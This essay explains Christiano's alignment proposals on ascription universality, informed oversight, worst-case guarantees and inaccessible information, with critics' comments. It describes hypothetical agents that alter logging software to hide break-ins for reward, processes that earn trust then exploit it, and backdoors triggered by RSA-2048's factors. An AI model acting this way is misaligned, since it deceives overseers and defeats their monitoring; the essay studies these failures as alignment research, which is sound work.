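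Christiano then says that A epistemically dominates C, from the observer's point of view, if A's stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

### Matching the overseer to the computation

No fixed overseer A can epistemically dominate every computation, because there are always larger computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considered a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources depend on the computation C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

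He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. In reply to a comment, he gave the example that max-HCH, a version of HCH that uses perfect optimisation, should with a budget of kn dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. An overseer whose budget had to grow much faster than that would be hard to use in a competitive method.

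In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on the complexity of C, and its optimisation is perfect. A[C] could be max-HCH, or a debate between perfect debaters that runs longer when C is more complex. A third candidate uses HCH to score how informative a piece of advice would be for a question. A perfect search finds the advice with the highest score, and HCH then answers the question using that advice. The advice may be about as long as the description of C.

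Shah explains that perfect optimisation helps greatly here. Suppose one program has studied neural networks, another has studied how democracies respond to crises, and both subjects are relevant to whether AI might cause a catastrophe. A perfect search finds whatever matters most without effort, so A only has to understand and report that. But reporting it in plain English may be hard, and a search for the most convincing argument might find a false one. Christiano expected all of these candidates to need his earlier restriction on what each person may read, and thought that even this might not be secure enough.

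In the practical version, the optimisation is imperfect, and A[C] can use C itself as a hint. C is typically a process that trains a neural network on some data and then runs it on new inputs. The debaters might train jointly with the network, sharing its weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They could also point to individual training examples. Alternatively, HCH could use interpretability techniques to examine the network's internal workings.

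Christiano did not expect a practical procedure to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was. That left two questions: whether the procedure would be universal with perfect optimisation, and whether shared weights or interpretability could make up for imperfect optimisation. He thought none of his practical suggestions would plausibly be enough without further mechanisms. He still preferred to work on the idealised version, so he could find out what universality requires without also worrying about algorithms.

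### Computations that are hard to dominate

The observer can have good reason to trust C even without understanding its method. Christiano's example is a C that searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of pictures correctly, then runs that program on a new picture. The program's record is a good reason to believe what it implies about the new picture, for instance that the picture contains a curve often found in pictures of dogs. A therefore has to know this too, however obscure the program is.

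In most of Christiano's hard cases, C searches for a program f that correctly answers a set of past questions, then uses f to answer new ones. Christiano considered several things f might be doing and asked whether HCH could learn whatever f knows. He described the discussion as extremely informal.

Deduction is the easiest case. Suppose f reasons in short steps from a few axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If HCH can see the past questions, it can follow f's steps and check how well the axioms account for the answers. Suppose the claim about Bob starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and each of 20 hands went in a way that is twice as likely if the claim is true. Together, the hands multiply the odds in its favour by 2^20, or about a million, bringing them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Once HCH accepts the axioms,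 it can make the same deductions as f.

A simulation is a harder case. Suppose f answers questions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. HCH can confirm the laws of motion the same way it confirmed the axioms, and can run the simulation forward, but the result is a list of the atoms' positions. A reasonable method might ascribe extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob to this computation, and HCH has to arrive at those beliefs from the list.

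To do so, HCH needs what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, which relates low-level facts in the computation to high-level facts about the world. One such hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice, and that a certain motion of part of the cluster is Alice speaking. HCH can search for such hypotheses and test them. A good one will account for facts about Alice that HCH already has and would otherwise have to explain separately. It should also be consistent with what HCH knows about people, for instance that Alice can't be on both sides of the room at once. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than the original search for f. Since f has to answer questions about people rather than atoms, part of the correspondence must already be in f.

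His most elaborate case is a forecaster that reasons in a way no person would. Each day it predicts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a square matrix of numbers, M, in which each row and its matching column represent a statement that may be true or false. Row 0 represents "the market will rise". M(i, j) is treated as the probability that statements i and j are both true, so M(0, 0) is the forecast. The program imposes the constraints that real probabilities would have to satisfy. For example, if statements i and j together imply statement k, then M(i, j) cannot exceed M(i, k). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, a condition that the averages of products of real quantities always meet. Among the matrices that satisfy these constraints, the program picks the one with the largest log determinant and outputs M(0, 0).

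A small example has three statements: "the market will rise", "the central bank will cut interest rates", and a third that is known to be true. The program's only other information is that a cut would make the market rise. If p is the probability of a rise and q is the probability of a cut, the determinant is q(1 − p)(p − q). The three factors add up to 1, so the determinant is largest when each is 1/3, which gives q = 1/3 and p = 2/3. The program outputs 2/3 as its forecast. Its matrix also contains 1/3, which a reasonable method would interpret as a belief about the central bank. The program never outputs that number, and nothing in the program connects the row containing it to banks.

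In this small version, the answer is easy to recognise as sensible because it gives equal weight to the three possible outcomes. A matrix with thousands of rows would be much harder to check. There may be an argument that maximising the determinant tends to produce accurate beliefs, but Christiano didn't want A to depend on it. The argument might be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the program. He thought there was no clean argument of this kind for many effective ways of reasoning.

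So A has to learn from the program's success, which directly supports only the claim that the program's forecasts are good. To reach the belief about the central bank, A needs a bridging hypothesis about what the rows of the matrix represent, and then a reason to trust what it reads in them. Christiano hoped that a careful Bayesian would compare two explanations. In the first, the program just happens both to respect a set of constraints and to forecast well. In the second, the rows stand for real events, and the actual state of the world tends to match the matrices with a high determinant. The second explanation accounts for both the constraints and the good forecasts. If it is also simpler, the Bayesian will come to accept it, along with the belief about the central bank.

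Christiano himself said that this is more a hope than an argument. He had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to the situation. Adam Shimi, who wrote a long explanation of the post in 2020, added that the approach relies on every good heuristic having a simple enough explanation, which he believed but could not prove.

The last case is a process f that designs a better process g. People often trust a new program before they have tested it much, because they understand why it should work. So A can't always rely on a record of success. But if A already dominates f, it knows f's reasons for expecting g to work. A can then treat g as a new instance of the same problem, using everything f knew as well as what A knew before. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about agents that design new agents.

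He was much more worried about opaque computations that just work, because they give A no reasons to inherit, only a track record that can mislead. A process might give true answers for years to gain people's trust, while planning to exploit that trust later. Its record would be excellent evidence that its answers are good, but would contain no trace of the plan, which is what A needs to know about.

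### Whose trust counts

Dominance is always relative to an observer. Christiano defended this by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, and the condition addresses that expectation. If C proposes a computer with a back door that would actually work, A[C] will know about the back door. C can still fool A by luck, if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true, though the observer has no reason to expect this. Selecting from many computations may well turn up a lucky one, and in that case Christiano thought A should dominate the whole process, including the selection.

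Shimi at first took this to mean that a risk doesn't matter as long as people are too ignorant to see it, and he disagreed strongly. Hubinger pointed out that the condition has to hold whatever finite information the observer receives about the beliefs of A[C] and C, so no amount of research into what the two systems believe would persuade the observer that there was a danger. Shimi found this condition much stronger, though he still wasn't sure it was enough.

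Shah concludes that the definition requires the observer to trust A[C] over the observer's own beliefs, not just over C's. Let Φ be the information that A's estimate of X is about 0.7. The right-hand side of the equation is then about 0.7, so the observer's estimate must be too, whatever it was before.

That can hold only if A knows everything the observer knows. A commenter on Christiano's post asked what happens if X is a random number the observer has just thought of. A can only guess it, so the equation fails even if A is far better informed about everything else. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once the observer is told A's estimate of X, it should learn nothing more about X from any other information about the two sets of beliefs.

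Christiano replied with a case in which the weaker condition fails for the same reason. Suppose A and C know the contents of two boxes, each holding 0 or 1, and only the observer knows which box counts. X is the number in that box. If the boxes hold different numbers, A's estimate of X is one half, and the observer can't infer from it which box holds the 1. If the observer then learns what A believes about the box that counts, the observer knows X. So the weaker condition also requires A to know the observer's private fact.

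This means that the conclusions of any proof depend on a particular point of view. A debate that Christiano judges might be universal from his own point of view, but a debate that Alice judges could be universal from his point of view only if he believed that Alice knew everything he did. If Google's engineers built an assistant and showed that it was universal from their point of view, they could conclude that it served its users reasonably well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano thought this kind of disagreement was possible with any product.

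The difficulty is more serious when the people inside HCH may read only small inputs. HCH then can't be universal from the point of view of someone who still has the tacit knowledge that this restriction removes. At best, one could show that it is universal from the point of view of a less knowledgeable observer. A commenter saw no reason to trust such an observer. Christiano replied that you should be fairly pleased to learn that an AI would look safe to you if you knew little chemistry. It might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but you would not expect a safety problem in general. He also called the dependence on an observer an artifact of a deficient definition. A better definition would probably specify when a belief is justified, but philosophers have long worked on that question without reaching an answer he could use.

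### Reading beliefs into behaviour

Another commenter, apparently Stuart Armstrong, objected that nobody can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Armstrong had shown that you can't deduce what an agent wants from what it does without assumptions about how rational it is, and that preferring simple explanations does not help. *Figuring out what Alice wants* illustrates the result with a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win the hand, or she may love Bob, want to lose to him, and expect to lose. Her call fits opposite beliefs about Bob's cards. The commenter therefore thought Christiano's methods prescribe beliefs more than they ascribe them, except when the agent speaks your language and answers honestly.

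Christiano's definition partly avoids this, because he never has to decide what Alice really believes. A must dominate both readings, which it can do by knowing at least as much about Bob's cards as Alice's call could reveal under either one. The objection is stronger against the word "reasonable", because somebody has to decide which readings count. Christiano offers only a list of examples and the rule that the reading must not do the hard work. If the list leaves out the one reading under which a system is plotting something, an overseer could meet the definition without detecting the plot.

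### Knowledge left behind by training

Hubinger found a case in which the beliefs are no longer in the system. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, which he posted in February 2019 and based partly on points by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, he imagines an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers. Someone who could read its internal reasoning would discover beliefs that it doesn't state. He then imagines replacing the system with an enormous table that lists the deceptive system's output for every possible input. The table behaves exactly like the system but does no reasoning, so a method that looks for beliefs in its internal workings will find none and might wrongly pass it as safe.

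Hubinger argued that training can have an effect similar to building an AI system as a table, which nobody expects to do. A training process may do a lot of optimisation and produce a network that does little optimisation itself, with the results stored in its weights. He thought distilling an amplified team into a new assistant was a realistic way for this to happen.

Christiano agreed about the table but concluded that A should be compared with the process that filled it in. That process can be hard to dominate, even though the table itself is easy to dominate because it does no computation. The examples in his post already have this form, since C includes both f and the search for f.

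This answers Hubinger's case as an objection to the definition. Hubinger had already accepted that a definition could include the systems that helped create the one in question, and was more concerned about applying it. Even if researchers learned to see everything inside a trained network, they might also have to see everything that happened during training, which is much more to inspect and is partly gone by the time training ends.

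Hubinger also gave a different definition, in which a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This makes the property a kind of honesty. Christiano's earlier definition instead compared one system with all sufficiently simple computations. Christiano thought Hubinger's version was probably better in the long run, though harder to use in the arguments he wanted to make. He mentioned that Geoffrey Irving had been calling a similar property "belief closure" at OpenAI.

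### An open question

Shimi first took the post to be about the definition, but later thought he had misread it. He came to see it as being about the question of which concept captures people's intuition that one system can understand everything another system knows. Ascription universality is one attempt at an answer, which makes the question easier to discuss and shows where the difficulties are. On this reading, the examples matter more than the equation.

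Christiano's post supports Shimi's reading. Christiano called the definition preliminary, expected it to change before anyone built a system that satisfied it, and wanted to refine it alongside its uses. He also did not prove that HCH, debate or anything else is universal. But Shimi's reading makes the proposal very hard to refute, since any fault in the definition becomes a reason to look for a better one.

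Few people took up the question. When Shimi wrote, he found almost no public discussion beyond Shah's review and Hubinger's post. One later attempt, *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), written under Hubinger's guidance, drops the word "belief" on the grounds that Christiano had used it for several different things, and replaces it with any intelligible information that shapes what a system does. That definition needs a theory of which information causes which actions, and the post does not supply one.

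## Overseeing an agent with a universal overseer, 2019

Christiano accompanied his definition of universality with several shorter posts that apply it. In one of them, *Informed oversight*, he returned to the 2016 problem and argued that an overseer that is universal with respect to an agent can reward that agent properly. Shah found this the most believable of the applications. To him, the entire 2016 problem seemed to be that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows, which universality would fix. He saw this as the motivating example for caring about universality.

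### Guarding a computer system

The plagiarism example from 2016 had not convinced Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often commented on Christiano's proposals, that the problem was important. He told Christiano that he had never really understood the motivation, because he wasn't sure why it mattered whether an AI could make original art. The 2019 post instead uses the example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers.

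In a comment, Christiano explained how such an agent could go wrong. The owner gives it a high reward when nobody appears to have attacked. The agent searches for actions that will convince the owner of this, and it may find that disabling the means of detection works better than stopping the attackers. Likewise, an agent rewarded for acquiring resources might convince its owner that he has resources he doesn't have.

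Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent can either strengthen the system's defences or alter the software that keeps the log. If it strengthens the defences, attackers get in on 10% of days, and the log records each break-in. If it alters the software, attackers get in on 50% of days, but the log is always clean. An agent that earns 1 for each day with a clean log and 0 for each day with any sign of a break-in would average 0.9 by strengthening the defences and 1 by altering the software, so it alters the software.

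The overseer could watch everything the agent does and still miss an attack. Christiano pointed out that seeing a sequence of bits cross an interface gives you almost no information about what the bits will do. The overseer has to understand whatever the agent understands about them, because even a mundane gap in the overseer's understanding could hide an attack as well as not seeing the bits at all.

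### The argument line by line

As in the 2016 notation, B is the overseer, A is the agent, and U(a) is the true value of an action a. 𝔼ᴮ denotes the overseer's expectations and 𝔼 denotes our own. The argument assumes that B dominates A from our point of view, so that nothing we could learn about their beliefs would make us depart from B's estimates.

B rewards each action with its own estimate of the action's value:

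r(a) = 𝔼ᴮ[U(a)]

Now suppose A can take either a1 or a2, and takes a1. If A always takes the action with the higher reward, then

𝔼ᴮ[U(a1)] ≥ 𝔼ᴮ[U(a2)]

Let X be the difference in true value, U(a1) − U(a2). The last line says that B's estimate of X is at least zero. Let Φ be the fact that A chose a1. Leaving ties aside, this depends only on which of B's two estimates is higher, so it is a fact about B's beliefs, and dominance applies to it:

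𝔼[X|Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴮ[X]|Φ] ≥ 0

The equality is the definition of dominance. The inequality holds because if A chose a1, B's estimate of X can't be negative. So even after learning that A chose a1, we must expect it to be at least as good as a2.

In the security example, suppose the value of an action is the share of days without a break-in. Because the agent knows what the altered software does, a universal overseer knows too. It therefore gives the alteration a reward of 0.5 and the stronger defences a reward of 0.9. The agent strengthens the defences, and we agree with its choice.

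The words "even after learning that A chose it" matter a great deal because an overseer's mistakes do the most harm when something is searching for them. Suppose B trusts clean logs. We may think its scores are about right on average, since most clean logs are clean because nothing happened. But once we learn that an agent with a better understanding of the software has searched for the change that would give the cleanest log, we should trust the score much less.

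In a comment on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano explained to Wei Dai that dominance also covers cases where we learn more than the agent's choice. If the agent is plotting something and the overseer can't tell, then the plotting is no evidence that anything bad is about to happen. He considered this much stronger than a fixed limit on the probability of failure. It also applies to weaknesses in the overseer's own reasoning. If the agent has a plan that works because the overseer predictably overlooks a certain kind of consequence, the overseer will know about that too.

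This argument reaches much the same conclusion as the one from 2016, which relied on the agent's own estimate of U. The new argument is made from our point of view and doesn't need the agent to have any such estimate. It shows only that we expect the chosen action to be no worse than the alternatives, and all of them may be bad.

### What the argument takes for granted

Shah called the argument semi-formal and noted that it assumes no distribution shift, meaning that the agent never meets situations unlike those in its training. B's rewards shaped the agent's behaviour only in training, so in a new situation the agent may not take the action that B would have rewarded most. If it doesn't, the second line of the argument is false.

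That line can also fail when the situation stays the same, because training may not produce an agent that maximises reward. In the discussion with Wei Dai, another participant described an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious aim and look good to the overseer, then presents each with an innocent explanation. Wei Dai replied that a very similar agent that cared slightly less about the malicious aim and slightly more about looking good would earn a higher reward, so further training should move towards that agent until the malicious aim disappears. The other participant agreed that this holds in theory, but said that reinforcement learning does not guarantee it in practice.

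B also has to dominate the process that trained the agent, for the reason Hubinger gave with his lookup table. Suppose training tries thousands of small habits and keeps one that happens to make the log look clean. The trained agent may have no information about why it has the habit, and then an overseer with all the agent's information could still lack the explanation. Any evidence about the habit is in the training record.

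No one had shown that any overseer is universal, either. If the argument is sound, it turns the problem of rewarding an agent into that of building a universal overseer, which is progress only if the second problem is easier to work on. Christiano thought so because several other parts of his plan seemed to need the same thing.

### Rejecting actions the overseer does not understand

Wei Dai questioned whether the plan needed a universal overseer. He asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any proposed action if it couldn't see the reason for it. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but that should be acceptable, because amplification would produce a better overseer in the next round.

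Christiano replied that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he suspected that much intelligent behaviour depends on regularities of this kind. Suppose the agent has learned from years of traffic that restarting a certain service at night prevents break-ins, and nobody can say why. An overseer that rejects what it can't explain won't allow the restart. An amplified overseer may eventually explain it, but by then the agent will be more capable and will have found subtler measures that the new overseer can't explain. The aligned agent always lags behind an agent trained only on results, so it isn't competitive.

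Wei Dai next suggested that the agent could explain its action. Christiano saw two problems with this. First, the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and getting agents to supply those reasons leads to debate, which may or may not work. Second, an agent may know something because of a complicated pattern across all its training data, which no hint of reasonable length would convey.

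The original danger returns if the agent explains only that the action works and leaves the overseer to look at the results for itself. Suppose the overseer approves of the nightly restart because the logs have been clean ever since. It can't tell whether the restart keeps attackers out or merely hides them, but the agent may know.

Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a workable rule. Any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, so the rule doesn't separate actions to accept from actions to reject.

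Wei Dai proposed that the overseer should ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. It would sometimes approve of an action whose bad consequences it hadn't foreseen, but it would make the same mistakes if it decided alone. Christiano disagreed, arguing that someone who works out a sophisticated plan unaided understands why it should work, unless they found it by luck or by a very powerful search. He thought powerful searches were dangerous for the same reason the agent was.

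Some of the disagreement between Wei Dai and Christiano came from a misunderstanding, which both eventually recognised. Wei Dai had assumed that the overseer approves only of actions whose good consequences it can foresee, as in Christiano's early essay on approval-directed agents. In the security example, the overseer looks at the results instead. Christiano said he had been discussing two proposals at once. An overseer that relies on its own foresight gives up competitiveness, and one that relies on results may reward an agent for hiding attacks. Wei Dai noted that the 2019 post went straight to the second danger and didn't seem to contain the word "competitive".

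He had one more good objection. Christiano had admitted that overseers also need to reason that actions like this one have turned out well before. A human defender who reasons this way with an imperfect detector could make the same mistake without any AI agent, by trying many measures and relying more and more on one that happens to fool the detector. So an overseer that makes its own decisions doesn't always understand why they work either. Christiano had already granted that this kind of reasoning can cause trouble even for an agent trained on foresight alone, and that leaving it out makes the agent less competitive. But the human defender's error is an accident, whereas an agent trained on clean logs may come to know that the measure hides attacks and choose it for that reason. Informed oversight concerns the second case, in which the agent knows something that the overseer can find out.

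### How much the overseer must understand

Wei Dai guessed that the agent has an advantage over the overseer because training gives it a kind of memory of every example it has seen, while the overseer judges each new action from a fixed state of knowledge. He asked whether giving the overseer the training data would solve the problem. Christiano thought this was a reason to believe that informed oversight isn't impossible, but that it wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that the overseer can learn as much from the data as the agent did.

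In another thread, Wei Dai considered what full understanding would involve. Alex Zhu had asked whether HCH could epistemically dominate a theorem prover that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the mathematician who reached many of his results by intuitions that nobody else could follow. Wei Dai supposed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the prover, find out why it works and then reason the same way. But an overseer that understands everything in the model it is training is in effect writing a program by hand, nudging the model's numbers a little at a time. Ordinary programming already competes poorly with machine learning, and programming by nudges would presumably do worse. Wei Dai concluded that, on this reading, Christiano's whole plan had little hope of being competitive.

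Christiano answered that the overseer has to know the facts the model knows, which is much less than fully understanding what the model is doing. He gave the example of linear regression, in which a computer fits a weighted sum to data. The sum might predict house prices from floor area and age. Choosing the weights by hand would be far more work than letting the computer fit them, but the fitted model probably doesn't know anything about houses that you don't, so an overseer could use it without reverse engineering it.

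An overseer may likewise use an intuition just because it works, as long as the intuition affects only predictions that can be checked on the kind of data where it has proved reliable. Suppose Ramanujan has an intuition that a theorem is true, and a proof later confirms it. If this happens often, you can trust his intuition about theorems. You have a further obligation only if the intuition also implies things you can't check.

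Even then, Christiano thought ordinary Bayesian reasoning might be enough. It would compare the hypothesis that a process P's statements are true with the hypothesis that they are true only where you can check them. Wei Dai worried that the second hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which would be far too high for a plan that depends on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from.

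The figure has to come from the prior probabilities. Under both hypotheses, every check will succeed, so no number of checks can shift the odds between them. If the first hypothesis starts out 1,000 times as likely as the second, that ratio will be the same after a million checks, and the chance that the second is true of at least one of 20 independent processes is about 2%. If the odds start out even, the chance that all 20 are sound is about one in a million. Wei Dai's worry is therefore reasonable wherever the simpler hypothesis doesn't start out much more probable.

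Christiano added that a process whose statements are true only where someone checks them is probably not catastrophic unless it is optimising to make the system fail. Earlier in the discussion, he had described one such process, which makes true statements to earn trust and later exploits it. Wei Dai had also asked whether the overseer only had to make sure that the model wasn't doing anything malign, which might be a lot easier. Christiano replied that the overseer instead needs to know which facts the model knows, and that this doesn't depend on anyone's notion of "malign".

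### What the extra oversight costs

A universal overseer is likely to need much more compute than the agent, while a competitor may need almost none to calculate its reward. Christiano thought this was acceptable as long as the overseer doesn't have to score many actions. If scoring an action takes ten times as much compute as choosing it, scoring every action makes training take eleven times as much. Scoring one action in ten doubles the compute, and scoring one in a hundred adds 10%. The agent would then have to learn from mostly unscored experience, which Christiano called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. He said that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

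Wei Dai wasn't sure that giving up reinforcement learning would be a loss. People usually train on rewards because they have no one to demonstrate the task, because judging takes less effort than demonstrating, or because they want the system to surpass the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply here, because the amplified overseer can demonstrate the task at the level the agent is supposed to reach. Another participant suggested that finding an action the overseer approves of might still take much less computing power than imitating the overseer. Christiano agreed, and said he couldn't see how a developer could compete using imitation unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. He thought an imitator would need informed oversight too, because even though the overseer's example would set the right target, the trained system might still contain sophisticated reasoning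 aimed at something else.

Wei Dai also suspected that an elaborate overseer would make the agent itself less efficient. An agent with a simple reward function can learn that function accurately and use it to test many possible actions before taking one. An agent trained by an elaborate overseer has to predict a much more complicated judgement. Its model of that judgement will be rougher and slower, so it can test fewer actions and may choose worse ones. This problem remains even if the overseer scores fewer actions in training.

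### Misbehaviour the agent does not know about yet

The problem is harder after training, when there is no overseer to reward the agent. In his companion post *Worst-case guarantees*, Christiano asks how to make sure that an agent will never behave unacceptably, whatever it encounters. His example, which he called silly, involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Because no one has found these primes, an agent that learned to behave well until it saw them, and badly from then on, would behave perfectly throughout its training.

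A universal overseer may not detect a disposition to deceive that nothing has triggered, because the overseer knows only what the agent knows at the time. An agent with such a disposition isn't planning to deceive anyone, and can't really be said to know that it will.

Christiano proposed a form of adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the agent behave unacceptably, and the agent is then trained to behave well on them. In this case, the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input that triggers the unacceptable behavior. Christiano therefore wanted to let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, such as "the agent sees the factors of RSA-2048", and called this description a pseudo-input. The overseer then has to judge from the agent's internal workings how the agent would behave in that situation.

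Hubinger took up the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he quotes Christiano's two requirements for pseudo-inputs. If the agent would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to discover this fairly easily. It must also not be too hard for the agent to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. These requirements are in tension. If the adversary may describe any situation at all, it can propose "a situation in which the agent wants to kill everyone", and no agent behaves acceptably in that situation. Pseudo-inputs must therefore be allowed to describe what the input contains but not how the agent responds to it.

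Shah had been sceptical of an earlier version of this plan, but the new post made him significantly more optimistic. He had thought the plan relied on people understanding the agent well enough to vouch for it. He now saw that the techniques for examining the agent are meant to help the overseer and the adversary, which can become more capable as the agent does. He still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. It may be enough to find the situations in which the agent is actively working against people, and these may form a more natural category. Experiments could provide evidence on this, but as the RSA case shows, success in every observed case doesn't rule out an undiscovered trigger.

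### Human welfare inside a physical model

In the approaches described so far, the overseer scores an agent's actions. Some systems instead learn a model of the world and use it to plan. In *Universality and model-based RL*, Christiano considers using amplification to separately learn a set of possible world models and a utility function that measures how good an outcome is. A standard planning algorithm then searches for actions that the models predict will lead to good outcomes.

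Some of the models may be malicious. Such a model makes accurate predictions to gain influence over the planner, and later uses that influence for its own ends. Christiano suggested two ways in which universality could help. A malicious model knows its own goals, so a universal HCH would know them too and could discard the model. Alternatively, HCH could decide how plausible each model is before any data come in. To gain influence, a malicious model must predict better than its rivals, which requires better background assumptions. If HCH is universal, its assumptions are at least as good as any the malicious model could use, so the model has no advantage.

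The utility function is harder. Suppose the best model is a detailed physics simulation that predicts the position of every particle a year from now. To evaluate this outcome, the utility function must identify the people among the particles and determine how they are doing. If the model contains information about their welfare that the utility function misses, the planner may choose a future that only looks good.

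Universality is necessary here, because any fact the model knows may be relevant to how good the outcome is. Shah wasn't sure it would be sufficient. It would be if the simulation can be said to know whether the people in it are happy, but that depends on what "know" means, which Christiano hadn't settled. *Towards formalizing universality* has the same difficulty with the simulated room containing Alice and Bob. Christiano assumed for the moment that some reasonable method would ascribe beliefs about them to a computation that models only atoms. If no reasonable method does, an overseer could meet the definition of universality and still not know whether Alice is happy.

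### Harmful reasoning inside HCH

All of these uses rely on HCH as the overseer, and HCH could go wrong. An HCH tree might contain 10^100 people, passing ideas to one another. Some ideas spread better than others, and in a group that large, selection among ideas should be much stronger than the selection that produced humans. It could produce lines of reasoning that have aims of their own, even if every person in the tree means well. Christiano had already cited this kind of selection as one reason for defining universality so broadly.

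*Universality and consequentialism within HCH* proposes having HCH check itself. This version, called filtered HCH, passes a record of its reasoning to a filter before returning an answer. The filter uses further copies of filtered HCH to find the best argument that something in the record is harmful, and then to judge whether the argument is right. It does this three times. If the filter judges the reasoning harmful, filtered HCH returns a special symbol instead of the answer. The hope is that reasoning aimed at corrupting HCH relies on information about why the attempt could work, and that a universal checker will have that information too.

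Shah works out how much this might help in an easy case, where each computation of a given size independently turns harmful with a small probability ε. The checker needs a budget k times as large, so each check fails with probability kε. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three checks fail, which has a probability of roughly k²ε². With ε at one in a million and k at 10, that is about one in 10 billion (or three in 10 billion, counting all three pairs of checks that could fail).

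But if a particular question is likely to corrupt anyone who considers it, the three checks will tend to fail together, and repeating them will achieve little. As Shah understood it, the hope was that harmful reasoning has to be built on top of well-meaning people, so only a small part of a computation can be harmful, and a checker too small to be corrupted in the same way could find that part. He said he particularly didn't understand this section of the post and wanted a concrete example of how such reasoning could arise. Public work on the proposal was still aimed at explaining it in December 2021, when *Universality and the “Filter”* refined the definition of universality to describe the filter more clearly.

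## Inaccessible information, 2020

In 2019, Christiano had to assume that someone could reasonably ascribe beliefs about Alice to a simulation of her atoms. *Inaccessible information*, from June 2020, starts with a simpler case, in which developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next and correct it when it is wrong. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking. But training only rewarded it for predicting her words, so it can't necessarily answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" The developers can ask it what she would say in different situations, but they have to work out what she is thinking themselves.

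Christiano called information like this inaccessible. He thought it very plausible that AI systems would build up important knowledge of this kind, and that this might be a central feature of the alignment problem. He had asked in 2016 and 2019 what an overseer needs to know, and in 2020 he asked which facts people can train a model to report.

### Two routes to a fact

The informal definition has two parts. Under the first, information is accessible if you can check it directly, using other accessible information. For example, you can check a claim about what Alice will do by waiting to see. You can also use a randomised experiment to check, with some margin of error, what she would do in a situation you can create, but not in one you can't. Some facts are harder to check than others, but for simplicity Christiano counted a fact as checkable if someone can test it even once during training.

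The second route is transfer. A model that answers correctly about things you can check may also be right about things you can't. Suppose developers train a model to predict the next day, and the simplest model that does this well is an accurate simulation of physics. If they run the simulation for longer, it may predict next month just as accurately. Christiano found this kind of transfer dicey and said he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

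Christiano thought transfer was less likely in Alice's case. Even if the simplest way to predict her words is to model her thoughts, the model is unlikely to start describing those thoughts in English unprompted, because it would need extra machinery to turn its internal numbers into a description. He called this the "last mile" and expected that models would fairly often do almost all the work needed to answer a question and still be unable to answer it.

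Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two routes, so the routes can be chained. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer from Hubinger's mentoring programme, gives the example of a hurricane forecast. You can check tomorrow's weather, so you can train a short-term forecaster and come to trust it. If the forecaster also works further ahead, you can use it to test another model that forecasts hurricanes long in advance.

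A commenter was puzzled by the second route, because a model can easily produce false answers to questions that nobody can check. Christiano replied that the weight of Neptune is accessible if the model's training transfers so that the figure it produces is correct, or at least gives real evidence about the weight. Producing a figure isn't enough. The commenter answered that this wouldn't help much in practice, because if you can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer, you have no reason to believe the figure even when it is right. The objection seems sound, since a fact can be accessible on Christiano's definition even if nobody can recognise the answer as true.

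In the same reply, Christiano sketched a version that was more formal but, he said, less correct. He treated a question f as a function that gives an answer for every possible world, and wrote f(w) for its answer in the actual world, w. He then encoded each question as a string, R(f), and considered the simplest rule that turns R(f) into f(w) for every accessible question. A new question g is accessible by transfer if, for some choice of encoding, you can find a string r that the same rule turns into g(w). If the rule is a physics simulation and the strings contain dates, putting in a later date is enough, but there may be no string that makes the rule describe Alice's thoughts.

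Christiano listed further candidates in pairs:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What your financial statement shows | How much money you really have |
| Whether you are coughing | What is happening in your immune system |
| How senators will vote | Which alliances and agreements exist in the senate |
| What is on your computer screen | Whether someone has compromised the computer |
| The market price of a company | What its intellectual property is really worth |
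| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a component has damage that is hard to see |
| What the news shows from 5,000 miles away | What is actually happening there |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |
| What will happen tomorrow | What will happen in a year, if models don't transfer that far |

The pair about arguments bears directly on debate, which trains its debaters on what convinces a judge.

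Another commenter suspected that "What is Alice really thinking?" often has no unique answer, unlike questions about facts that exist but take a lot of work to find out. In that case, the commenter argued, people should want an AI system that works out what is relevant and helpful to say about Alice, rather than one that looks for a fact that doesn't exist. This is a fair point about Alice, but it doesn't apply to the damaged component or the compromised computer.

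### Knowledge with only a track record behind it

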